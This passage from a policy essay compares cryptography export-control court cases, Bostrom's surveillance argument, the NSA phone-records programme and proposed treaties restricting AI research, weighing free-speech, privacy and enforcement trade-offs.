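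The Clipper chip was also voluntary, so criminals could use something else. In 1994 Blaze found a flaw that would let people use the chip's encryption while making the government's copy of the key useless. AT&T was the only company to make a complete product with the chip, a telephone attachment that cost over $1,000, and the government had promised to buy many of them.

The administration tried again in 1996 with a version in which private companies would hold the keys, then gave up in late 1997. The European Commission rejected key escrow that year, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support it. Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people who had been involved, and most gave the technology industry the main credit for defeating the plan. Companies had argued that foreigners would not buy products that the US government could unlock. One former NSA official thought that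 court rulings and public anger about privacy had mattered more. The interviewees were recalling events from more than 20 years earlier, and some had reputations to defend, but their accounts agree fairly well. Baker thought that privacy groups were formidable with Silicon Valley's support and much less so without it.

### Bernstein's four pages of code

Daniel Bernstein wrote Snuffle, an encryption program less than four printed pages long, as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He had noticed that the rules restricted encryption but not hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short code that people use to check whether the data has changed. Snuffle turned a hash function into an encryption method, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program, a plain-English version of it and his academic paper. It later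 said the paper was exempt. Bernstein sued in February 1995.

His case relied on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which requires people to get permission before they speak. A censor can quietly suppress criticism, and people who need the censor's approval may avoid saying anything that could annoy him.

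A federal trial judge ruled for Bernstein, and two of the three judges on the Ninth Circuit panel agreed in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Their opinion starts from the difference between source code and object code. Programmers write and read source code, and another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer can execute. The judges found that cryptographers use source code to explain their methods exactly, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that source code is different because it can control a machine, but the judges answered that expression is still protected when it is also useful.

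The judges then turned to the licensing system. Officials had almost unlimited discretion, they had no firm deadline to answer once an application went to the president, and no court could review a refusal. There was evidence that people in the field had begun to censor themselves. The judges held that the system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, but they kept the ruling narrow, saying that much software is not expressive and giving no opinion on object code. Their reasoning suggests that a licensing scheme with clear criteria, short deadlines and prompt court review would have a better chance of being upheld.

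Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to discuss ideas, but thought that nearly everyone else wants it for encrypting messages. He regarded the code as a tool for building an encryption machine, and exporting it as conduct more than speech. He thought Bernstein could challenge how the rules applied to his own work, but not the rules as a whole.

In September 1999 the court withdrew the majority's opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. In January 2000 the government relaxed the rules for publicly available source code, and the court sent the case back without rehearing it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

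Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict. A government lawyer assured the judge that officials did not want researchers to send an email every time they changed an algorithm. The judge relied on such assurances to dismiss the case in 2003 (Bernstein, 2003, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*), and she never decided whether the new rules were constitutional.

### Junger's website

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department, which had taken over most encryption licensing in 1996, told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but an electronic copy would need one if it contained the restricted code.

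A trial judge ruled that the First Amendment did not protect the encryption programs, but the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court said that what code does matters when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. But the government must show that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it.

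The judges did not decide whether the encryption rules passed this test, but told the trial court to consider the relaxed version of the rules. In a later comment, reproduced in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, Junger pointed out that his case is the leading precedent because the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its opinion. But the decision in Junger's case binds federal courts in only four states, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

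### Writing, publishing and exporting

Much of the argument in these cases arose because the government treated posting a program on the internet as an export. The table shows the rules before 2000.

| Activity | Licence for encryption code | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a program and using it at home | None | Nobody |
| Publishing it in a printed book | None | Nobody |
| Posting it online | Required, unless the author kept foreigners out | Anyone who published openly |
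| Sending it abroad, or giving it to a foreigner in the United States | Required | Exporters, and teachers with foreign students |

Four people who write a harmful program and tell nobody are in the first row. Controls on publishing and exporting affect them only by limiting what they can download from others.

A government could require a licence to write certain programs, but to enforce this it would have to find out what people were writing on their own computers, which raises separate problems under search and privacy law. The free-speech objection would probably be weaker than it was for Bernstein, because both appeals courts were protecting the exchange of ideas, and a group that keeps an attack program to itself is not sharing ideas with anyone else.

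### AI papers, training code and model weights

Research papers have the strongest First Amendment protection. The Ninth Circuit thought that even Bernstein's English translation of his code was closer to the core of the amendment than the code itself. Some treaty proposals would require AI researchers to submit papers for approval, and a law that did so would face the same objection.

The main exception is for publications that would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. In 1979 a federal judge used this reasoning to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, though the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. In Bernstein's case the government did not argue that the exception applied. Detailed instructions for making a pandemic virus might qualify, but a paper on a cheaper way to train language models would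 hardly do so, since any harm would depend on what other people later did with the method.

The reasoning in both cases applies well to training code, which is also source code. Like cryptographers, AI researchers publish code because a verbal description leaves out important details. Some important methods are also very short. The change that distinguishes AdamW, one of the innovations Barnett counted, takes only a few lines of code, which anyone could print in a book or on a T-shirt.

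Model weights are the hardest case. A model may have hundreds of billions of them, and nobody can read them as programmers read source code. Training sets them automatically, so no programmer chose each number to express something. In these respects they resemble object code, on which the Ninth Circuit gave no opinion. But researchers do share weights so that others can study how a model works, and the Sixth Circuit held that having a practical function does not rule out First Amendment protection. A court that followed the Sixth Circuit might protect the release of a small research model and still allow restrictions on a model that helps people attack power stations, if the government had good evidence of the danger.

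Scholars at the Cato Institute argue that developing, deploying and using AI all involve a great deal of expression that the First Amendment protects. They fear that a president could call a model dangerous in order to punish a company for its supposed political bias. That fear is reasonable, but it concerns what models produce and what their users say, and it does not establish that a file of weights is speech.

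Judge Nelson made the opposing argument in his dissent, and it applies better to model weights than it did to Snuffle, because most people who download a model want to run it and very few want to discuss its numbers. Nelson also quoted the trial judge in Junger's case, who saw no difference between encryption software and hardware that does the same job.

### The 2026 order to Anthropic

The government has since applied export law to AI models themselves. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company would need a licence before giving any foreigner access to them anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In the letter, the department gave as its reason that military intelligence officials in countries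 such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026).

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night, including Americans, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). It presumably had no quick way to tell which customers were foreign. A column in Business Standard called the order impossible to carry out as written because many people working on the models were not American. On 30 June the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026).

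The Anthropic order went further than the encryption rules. Bernstein and Junger wanted to share the code itself, whereas Anthropic's customers send questions to a model on computers the company controls and receive only answers. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export law and reports doubts that the law allows it. The restriction ended after 18 days, apparently before any court had ruled on it.

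The Cato Institute objects that the government did not have to publish its reasons, meet any fixed criteria or offer an appeal. The Ninth Circuit had found much the same faults in encryption licensing. Cato's objection is stronger than the claim that AI is speech, because it applies whether or not a model counts as expression. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law, according to a statement in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Emil Michael, a White House official, has since said that the government would probably impose such controls again on a company that did not cooperate.

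One letter stopped all use of two leading models within hours because a single company ran them. The same letter would have achieved very little if Anthropic had already published the weights. Officials could have punished the company, as they tried to punish Zimmermann, but everyone with a copy could have kept using the models. The order also affected far more innocent people than a search for a small group would. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Doing so would extend identity checks from people who rent chips to people who use chatbots.

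### Limits of the comparison

Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, by keeping thieves away from card numbers and medical records. The harm it does is mostly indirect, because it prevents the police from reading a criminal's messages. The Ninth Circuit suggested that restricting encryption might violate the public's privacy rights. An attacker can break into computers using an AI model that finds security holes, so a government that wanted to restrict such a model could point to a more direct harm than it could with PGP. Evidence of that harm is important under the Sixth Circuit's test.

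Encryption software also needs no special equipment. PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer, so once people had copies, governments had no supplier left to regulate. A large AI model still needs data-centre chips, so governments may keep some control even after its weights are published. But many biological design tools and smaller language models run on a single machine, and a government would find those about as hard to recall as PGP.

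## Bulk surveillance: the US phone-records programme and proposals to watch everyone

A government that cannot recall a harmful program can still try to catch the people who use it. If the government does not know who they are, it may have to watch everyone. The best-known argument that this could one day be necessary is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

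### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built an atomic bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Physicists might have tried to keep the method secret, but others would soon have rediscovered it. Even if governments had banned glass, people would have hidden some. Sooner or later somebody would have blown up a city out of hatred, greed or curiosity, and others would have followed.

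Bostrom hypothesises that technology will eventually reach a level at which the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless the world gets far better at policing individuals and at making states cooperate. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half, lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

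He goes through the milder remedies for a cheap weapon and finds each of them too weak on its own.

- **Secrecy** only buys time, because other people can make the same discovery.
- **Control of materials** fails when the materials are already everywhere.
- **Deterrence** fails against the few people who would attack even if they were certain to be caught.
- **Persuasion** would have to reach almost all of those people. Bostrom guesses that halving their number would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%.

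The last figure, which looks surprisingly low, follows from how little anyone knows about how many attackers it would take to devastate a civilisation. Suppose the number could be anything from one to a thousand, with each power of ten equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers lowers it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is a tenth of that range. If the range runs from one to a million, the same reduction is a twentieth of the range.

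That leaves preventive policing, stopping people while they are still preparing. Bostrom illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer at a monitoring station, who can speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that already have enough sensors. The software blurs intimate body parts, and other systems monitor the officers.

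Bostrom calculates that the whole world could have such a system for less than 1% of its output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For today's population of about 8.3 billion, that would be roughly $1.2 trillion a year. He thinks the system might save money at that price by preventing ordinary crime. The $140 is a condition in his argument, not an estimate of the current cost.

Bostrom has serious reservations about universal surveillance, which could protect dictators from rebellion, help a majority impose its beliefs on everyone, and make people bland and cautious. The paper does not weigh these dangers against the benefits, and he later told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that it "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and stricter customer checks by biotechnology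 suppliers.

### How well the argument fits AI research

Bostrom says that preventive policing depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from innocent activity. His tags would make a lot of AI research visible. They would also get round encryption, because the cameras would record whatever people typed and read.

It would still be hard to tell harmful work from harmless work. A camera pointed at the screen during the 2021 drug-discovery experiment would have recorded a chemist looking at lists of molecules, as on any other day. The tags also monitor people, so they could miss much of a project if AI agents did the work on a server that nobody was looking at.

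Bostrom's argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. Training a model to find security holes is not such an act, since companies pay people to do it. To prevent its misuse, police would have to judge what each researcher intended, which would give them far more discretion than his argument supports.

No known AI tool lets a small group cause devastation on the scale Bostrom describes, so his argument does not justify watching everyone today. He answers that waiting may be too risky, because a surveillance system would take years to build, while the warning before a cheap weapon spread could be as short as hours or days. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. But he admits that this would make oppression more likely, and quotes a warning that such a system would be hard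 to dismantle and dangerous in the wrong hands.

### Collecting every phone record

The United States has already tried collecting records on almost everyone to find a few dangerous people. In late 2001, after the 11 September attacks, the NSA began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. A secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, approved the programme from 2006 under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The public learned of it in June 2013 from documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked.

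The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, investigated the US phone-records programme. Its chairman, David Medine, explained to Congress how the programme worked (*Statement of David Medine*, 2014).

1. Certain telephone companies gave the NSA nearly all their call records every day. The records listed the numbers involved, the time and the length of each call, but not what anyone said.
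2. The NSA kept the records in a central database for five years.
3. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 officials had to find a reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, that it had a link to terrorism.
4. The search returned everyone in contact with that number, everyone in contact with those people, and everyone in contact with them in turn. The NSA called these steps "hops".
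5. The NSA reported promising links to the FBI and other agencies.

If each telephone is in contact with 75 others and no contacts overlap, the first hop covers 75 numbers, the second adds 5,625 and the third adds 421,875, for a total of about 428,000. The board recommended stopping at two hops, which would cut the total in this example to 5,700. From 2012 the database ran these searches automatically for every approved number and stored the results together. Analysts could then look through the stored results without showing new grounds for suspicion, which the board also wanted to change.

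The board concluded that the programme had no adequate legal basis. Section 215 let the FBI obtain records relevant to an investigation, but the NSA was collecting records before any investigation existed. The board found no deliberate abuse and attributed the NSA's breaches of the rules to the system's size and complexity.

### What the records revealed

The board had access to classified material but found no threat to the United States where the records had made a concrete difference to an investigation, and no unknown plot that they had helped to uncover. In seven years they had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Medine said the programme had been of "minimal value" in preventing terrorism.

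The records were more useful for learning about people investigators already suspected, though they mostly duplicated what the FBI could get by other means. They also helped show that some foreign plots had no American connection. This saved investigators time, but the board doubted that it justified collecting everyone's records. Two of the board's five members disagreed with its recommendation to end the programme.

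Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 with the USA Freedom Act. Telephone companies then kept their own records, and the NSA needed a court's approval to obtain those within two hops of a suspect. The new programme was much narrower but still reached a lot of people. In 2018 the NSA had 11 targets and received about 434 million call records, many of them duplicates. The companies had also sent records that the agency had no right to hold. The NSA deleted three years' worth of records and later stopped using the programme.

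The new version cost more than $100 million over three years, according to a statement by board members in PCLOB's 2020 report. It led to 15 intelligence reports, and PCLOB found that only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. That is more than $50 million for each report that contained something new. The members attributed the poor results partly to changes in technology since the original programme began.

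These findings are good evidence against collecting call records to find unknown people, but weaker evidence about Bostrom's panopticon, which would record what people say and do. Nobody can measure how many plotters avoided telephones because they feared the NSA, which also limits the findings. The analysts' need for a suspicious number before they could search is still relevant to both systems. Four friends with no links to known suspects would have been in the database, but no search would have started from them.

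### The arithmetic of rare events

Officials could instead run a test on everyone and investigate those it flags. But when violators are rare, even a very accurate test flags mostly innocent people. Suppose 100 people in a population of 10 million are breaking a rule on AI research, and the test catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The table compares the results with those from testing only 30,000 specialists, assuming they include all 100 violators.

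| | General population | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 10,000,000 | 30,000 |
| Violators | 100 | 100 |
| Violators flagged | 99 | 99 |
| Innocent people flagged | 99,999 | 299 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a violator | 0.1% | 25% |

If each alarm took an investigator two days to resolve, those from the general population would occupy about 900 investigators for a year, while those from the specialists would occupy four. Bostrom imagines that a frightened society might lock people up if it thought they had more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. Someone flagged in the general population would have only about a 0.1% chance of having broken even a rule about research.

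If a second test's mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, applying it to everyone already flagged would leave 98 violators and about 1,000 innocent people. But if one program flags a security researcher, the next probably will too, for the same reasons, so the real improvement would be smaller.

The 99% figure is also a generous assumption, because officials have hardly any known examples of dangerous projects from which to build such a test, whereas banks have many known cases of money laundering.

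Narrowing the search makes sense only if the violators are specialists. If 70 of the 100 violators are ordinary programmers adapting an open-weight model, even perfect surveillance of the specialists would miss all 70. Watching programmers too would bring back most of the false alarms. Officials can watch a small group fairly efficiently when dangerous work takes rare skills, but they lose that advantage as AI tools make those skills less necessary.

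### People who stop reading

Surveillance can also affect people whom nobody flags. A chilling effect occurs when people stop doing something lawful because they think someone is watching or might punish them. Medine expected the phone-records programme to have this effect on journalists' sources, whistleblowers and members of campaigning groups, since the government could see whom they called. Snowden's leaks gave researchers a chance to measure such effects, because people suddenly learned about surveillance that had gone on for years.

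In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jon Penney studied how often people read 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He chose the articles using a list of terrorism-related keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He had 415 internet users rate the subjects to check that people found them sensitive. The articles received about 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

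Penney fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after. The lines showed an immediate drop in traffic of over 30%, according to The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), whereas they would have roughly met if traffic had been declining gradually. Penney ran the same analysis on Wikipedia as a whole to check whether he was just measuring a general decline. The fall was larger for the subjects that people had rated as most sensitive, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016).

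The Signpost praised the care Penney took but pointed out that he had counted only desktop views, while readers were moving to their phones. A gradual move would change the slope of the lines more than it would cause a sudden drop, so it probably doesn't explain the whole result. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 is a bigger concern, because it probably sent many people to articles about terrorism, and part of the later fall may have been a return to normal. With only 32 monthly totals, it is hard to separate that return from an effect of the surveillance revelations.

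Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, compared Google's index of search volume for 282 terms in 11 countries before and after the leaks. Independent raters judged how sensitive each term was. Marthews and Tucker found a smaller effect than Penney did. One version of the paper reports a fall of about 10% for terms that might get a person into trouble with the government, while The Signpost cites 5%.

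Some readers exaggerated this finding. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, called it "a wild exaggeration" to say that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. The post described a small change that appeared in the United States but not in other countries. One of the two researchers, who also ran a privacy campaign group, had expected to find an effect. *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* explains that his co-author had not expected one.

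The two studies make it likely that some people avoided sensitive subjects for a while, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain. Neither measured how much research was lost. A student who drops a thesis on defending power stations against hackers gives up far more than one who skips an encyclopaedia article about dirty bombs. Students might be less willing to give up a thesis than an idle search, but they would also have more reason to fear that someone would notice it.

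### Privacy law on records and interception

American law gives weak protection to records held by companies, partly because of *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). In that case, the police had asked a telephone company to record the numbers that a robbery suspect dialled from home. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not a Fourth Amendment search because the suspect had voluntarily given the numbers to the company. The government later relied on the ruling to defend the phone-records programme, although it had collected the records of millions of people for years, not one man's for a few days.

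In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a week or more of a mobile phone's location records. A phone goes nearly everywhere with its owner, and the records let police look back at the movements of someone they did not suspect at the time. While investigating robberies of electronics shops, the FBI had obtained 127 days of records for Timothy Carpenter's phone, containing almost 13,000 data points. It had used a court order that required less evidence than a warrant.

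The judges in *Carpenter* said they were not overturning *Smith*, and gave no opinion on collection for national security. A cloud company's record that a customer rented eight chips for 87 hours is more like the telephone numbers in *Smith* than the record of Carpenter's movements, so officials could probably get it without a warrant. Customers would have a better argument against disclosure of a log of everything their chips had computed. Bostrom's tags would face legal obstacles well beyond *Carpenter*, because they would record inside people's homes.

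The European Court of Human Rights takes a different approach. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), a case about Britain's bulk interception of messages from international cables, it ruled that European states may intercept in bulk to look for serious threats, as long as safeguards apply at every stage. The intrusion grows as officials move from gathering messages to filtering, reading and keeping them.

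Britain had broken the rules in three ways. A minister, rather than someone independent of the government, had approved the interception. Warrant applications did not describe the kinds of search term officials would use. And officials could use search terms linked to a particular person without prior internal approval. European governments could meet all three requirements and keep intercepting, so the judgment regulates bulk surveillance more than it prevents it. But a system that records everyone inside the country would be much harder to defend than one that filters international traffic.

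### Section 702 in 2026

The United States still collects messages without individual warrants under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The law allows agencies to target foreigners outside the country. Agencies also collect the messages Americans send to those foreigners, and officials can later search the database for those Americans' messages.

Section 702 expired in June 2026, after the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up a version the House had passed. Lawmakers disagreed about what the lapse would mean, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Court orders that are still valid let the agencies continue collection until 17 March 2027, and the director of national intelligence testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced it, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew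 Section 702?*. He still wanted a prompt renewal because internet companies might otherwise refuse to cooperate.

The administration has asked Congress to act before Democrats take control in January, since they would probably demand stricter warrant requirements. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that eighty civil rights groups want limits that go well beyond Section 702. They object in particular that agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Some surveillance has also become less popular with voters. In the November elections, several cities voted to remove a company's roadside cameras or to require public approval for them.

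The FBI's director says that more than 99% of the bureau's searches follow the rules. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion article in Homeland Security Newswire, argues that this figure leaves out unrecorded searches. It cites press reports of a secret ruling that criticised agencies for using filtering tools to pick out Americans' messages without logging this as a search. If the reports are right, auditors had no record of those searches to check.

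### Letting machines do the watching

Carl Shulman, a researcher on risks from advanced AI, has suggested a way to monitor people or laboratories while keeping most of what they do private. Machines would inspect them, and humans would see something only if the machines found a violation. A laboratory could then open all its files to inspection without giving away trade secrets.

In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed police to walk a drug-sniffing dog around a car during a lawful traffic stop, partly because the dog reveals only whether illegal drugs are present. This reasoning is harder to apply to a program that looks for forbidden AI work. The drugs are illegal whoever has them, but the same AI model may be lawful for a hospital's security team and dangerous in a thief's hands, and a program cannot tell which from the file alone.

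In the earlier example, false alarms would also expose about 100,000 innocent people to human inspectors. Whoever runs the system can quietly add new violations to its list, and the dispute over unlogged searches suggests that outsiders would struggle to notice. Shulman's idea is more promising for a few licensed laboratories, where the owner and the government can both examine the software before they agree to use it.

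### Letting everyone watch

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the writer David Brin proposed a different safeguard, which was to let the public watch the authorities too. He expected cameras to spread whatever the law said, and thought the choice was who could see the pictures. He imagined two cities full of cameras, one where only the police can see the pictures and another where anyone can look through any public camera, including those inside the police station. Brin thought people would be freer in the second city, because officials who abused their power would also be caught.

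This addresses only part of the danger in Bostrom's scheme. A citizen who sees an officer misbehave cannot arrest the officer. Powerful people would also have more staff to look through the pictures, and more money to spend on staying out of them.

Letting everyone see everyone's work is especially ill-suited to AI research. Few neighbours could recognise a dangerous experiment, and those who could might copy it. A group that found a cheap way to do harm would reveal it to everyone else. Brin's safeguard therefore works better for watching the people who do the surveillance than for watching the research they are looking for.

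### Spending on resilience instead

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI will spread much as earlier technologies did, would put more effort into reducing the damage an attacker can do. They make this case in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable abilities may justify extraordinary government powers.

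They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it does three things:

- restricts people because of harms that have not happened yet
- limits the freedom of people who are not responsible for the harm
- bypasses the normal process of making laws

Bostrom's panopticon clearly does the first two. Whether it does the third depends on how a government introduces it. Narayanan and Kapoor want stronger justification for each of these features, especially when a less restrictive remedy exists, but they do not rule such measures out.

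They argue on practical grounds that trying to keep dangerous AI out of people's hands gains little time. AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to models over the internet, and eventually research itself. They challenge supporters of strong controls to say in advance where the restrictions would stop. They also expect the same demands to return with each new digital technology, so that temporary powers would gradually become permanent.

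Resilience is especially useful against small groups because nobody has to find them first. A hospital that has repaired its software is safer from both known and unknown attackers, and its patients give up no privacy. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that delaying a model's release for testing could help if defenders use the time, as Anthropic's partners did when they got early access to Mythos in April 2026.

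Some attacks are much harder to defend against than others. Companies can fix a security hole within days of learning about it, though many take far longer. Vaccines take months even when everything goes well, and the easy bombs in Bostrom's thought experiment would have no defence at all. Bostrom also supports protective work, such as monitoring outbreaks and improving air filters, but thinks it would leave the world exposed to weapons with no good defence. His disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is largely about how likely such weapons are, and nobody has good evidence on that.

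Governments have also been slow to pay for resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is because the US federal government is sluggish and because new rules for a few AI companies are easier to justify than changes across society. They warn that if officials keep putting off ordinary work on resilience, they may have to take extraordinary measures that cost more and achieve less.

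## Proposed treaties that would restrict AI research

Some researchers expect advanced AI to enable attacks that nobody can defend against. Resilience would not help against these, so they want governments to halt the research first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would do this. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

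The proposed treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until somebody knows how to build it safely. That could take decades. Its proponents argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the treaty. They were thinking more of large companies and secret state programmes than of small groups, but anyone who wants to ban research has to decide what to do about research that uses only a few chips.

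### What the draft would limit

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which other countries might join later. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training a model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
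| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

The draft treaty would ban training runs above a compute limit set well below what the leading models use. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the limit. For a mid-sized run under the limit, the developer would have to hand over all the training code and give officials supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the code could use only methods on an approved list.

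The draft treaty would not require approval for jobs that use fewer than 10^22 operations. Eight H100s running at 40% efficiency take about 36 days to perform that many, so a group could spend a month adapting an open-weight model without approval. The draft also encourages research on particular applications, as long as it does not make AI more capable in general. The treaty might therefore allow a group to build a tool for breaking into hospital computers, although criminal law would not.

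Because it is difficult to prove what a project is for, one clause of the draft treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is aiming to build superintelligence. Officials would then only have to prove the size of the run. Below the limits, they would still have to work out what the researchers were doing.

### Why the limit is 16 chips

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would break the rule by accident. The drafters optimistically estimate that a cluster that size would take a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a banned training run would be possible but impractical.

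The other reason is that officials have to be able to find the clusters. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They set the limit at 16 chips partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce, though they accept that the technical body might have to cut it to eight.

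Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and move it into a declared facility. They could use sales records, electricity data and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. The draft calls for reasonable efforts to monitor later sales but does not require a register of every chip. A group could own eight H100s without breaking any rule.

### Why the draft also bans research

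Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They give three reasons for doing it anyway.

The first is ordinary algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. To give the same protection, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall just as fast, from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. At the sixfold rate in the more recent estimate, it would take about a year and a half. Eventually home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try, so they would rather restrict a few thousand researchers now.

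They also worry about sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. Finally, somebody might find an entirely different approach to AI that needs far fewer chips.

The Transformer shows why some research could be hard to detect under these treaties. Its inventors ran their experiments on one machine with eight chips that are now old, so inspectors who watched only large clusters would have missed the work. Auditors stationed at Google, where the inventors worked, might have noticed it, but a similar idea could come from people who don't work at a company with auditors.

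The draft would restrict four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI
- training methods that would help people avoid the limits or the monitored facilities
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work, which in the United States would raise the same free-speech objections that Bernstein made to encryption licensing. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately widen the definition of restricted research for up to 30 days, which could make a researcher's lawful project illegal.

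### Twenty-eight ways to check a ban

Scher later catalogued 28 ways to verify such a ban. Eight are mainly for uncovering secret projects and 12 are for monitoring known organisations. Five check what declared chips are doing, and three aim to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. The table shows how the main ones would work and what each could do about an unknown small group.

| Method | How it works | Who comes under scrutiny | Use against an unknown small group |
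|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower rewards | Governments pay and protect people who report violations | The people they report | Good, if a member talks |
| Intelligence gathering | Agencies follow messages, payments, hiring and publications | Suspects and people who resemble them | Some, if the group leaves traces |
| Interviews | Officials ask researchers about their recent work | Known researchers | Little, unless an interviewee knows the group |
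| International warrants | A judge approves a search of premises, files and computers | Whoever uses the premises | Good, once officials have an address |
| Resident auditors | Inspectors work full time inside an organisation | Its staff | None |
| Automated code review | An AI system reads an organisation's code and reports violations | Its staff | None |
| Chip monitoring | Software classifies what declared chips are running | Data centres and their customers | Some, if the group rents chips |

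Scher ranks the methods within each group by weighing their likely effectiveness against drawbacks such as lost privacy. He calls the ranking informal, and it is not an independent assessment because he helped write the draft treaty.

### Informants, intelligence and interviews

One proposal for detecting secret projects lists whistleblowers first. It would reward them on the model of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets and pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. The commission has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Four people with a rented server could not pay a large penalty, so a government would need another source of money for the reward.

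The draft treaty would also cancel confidentiality agreements that stop employees from reporting violations, and offer asylum to informants and their families. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes whistleblower protection as a way for employees to vouch for what their employers say, so these protections could also help an honest company prove that it is complying.

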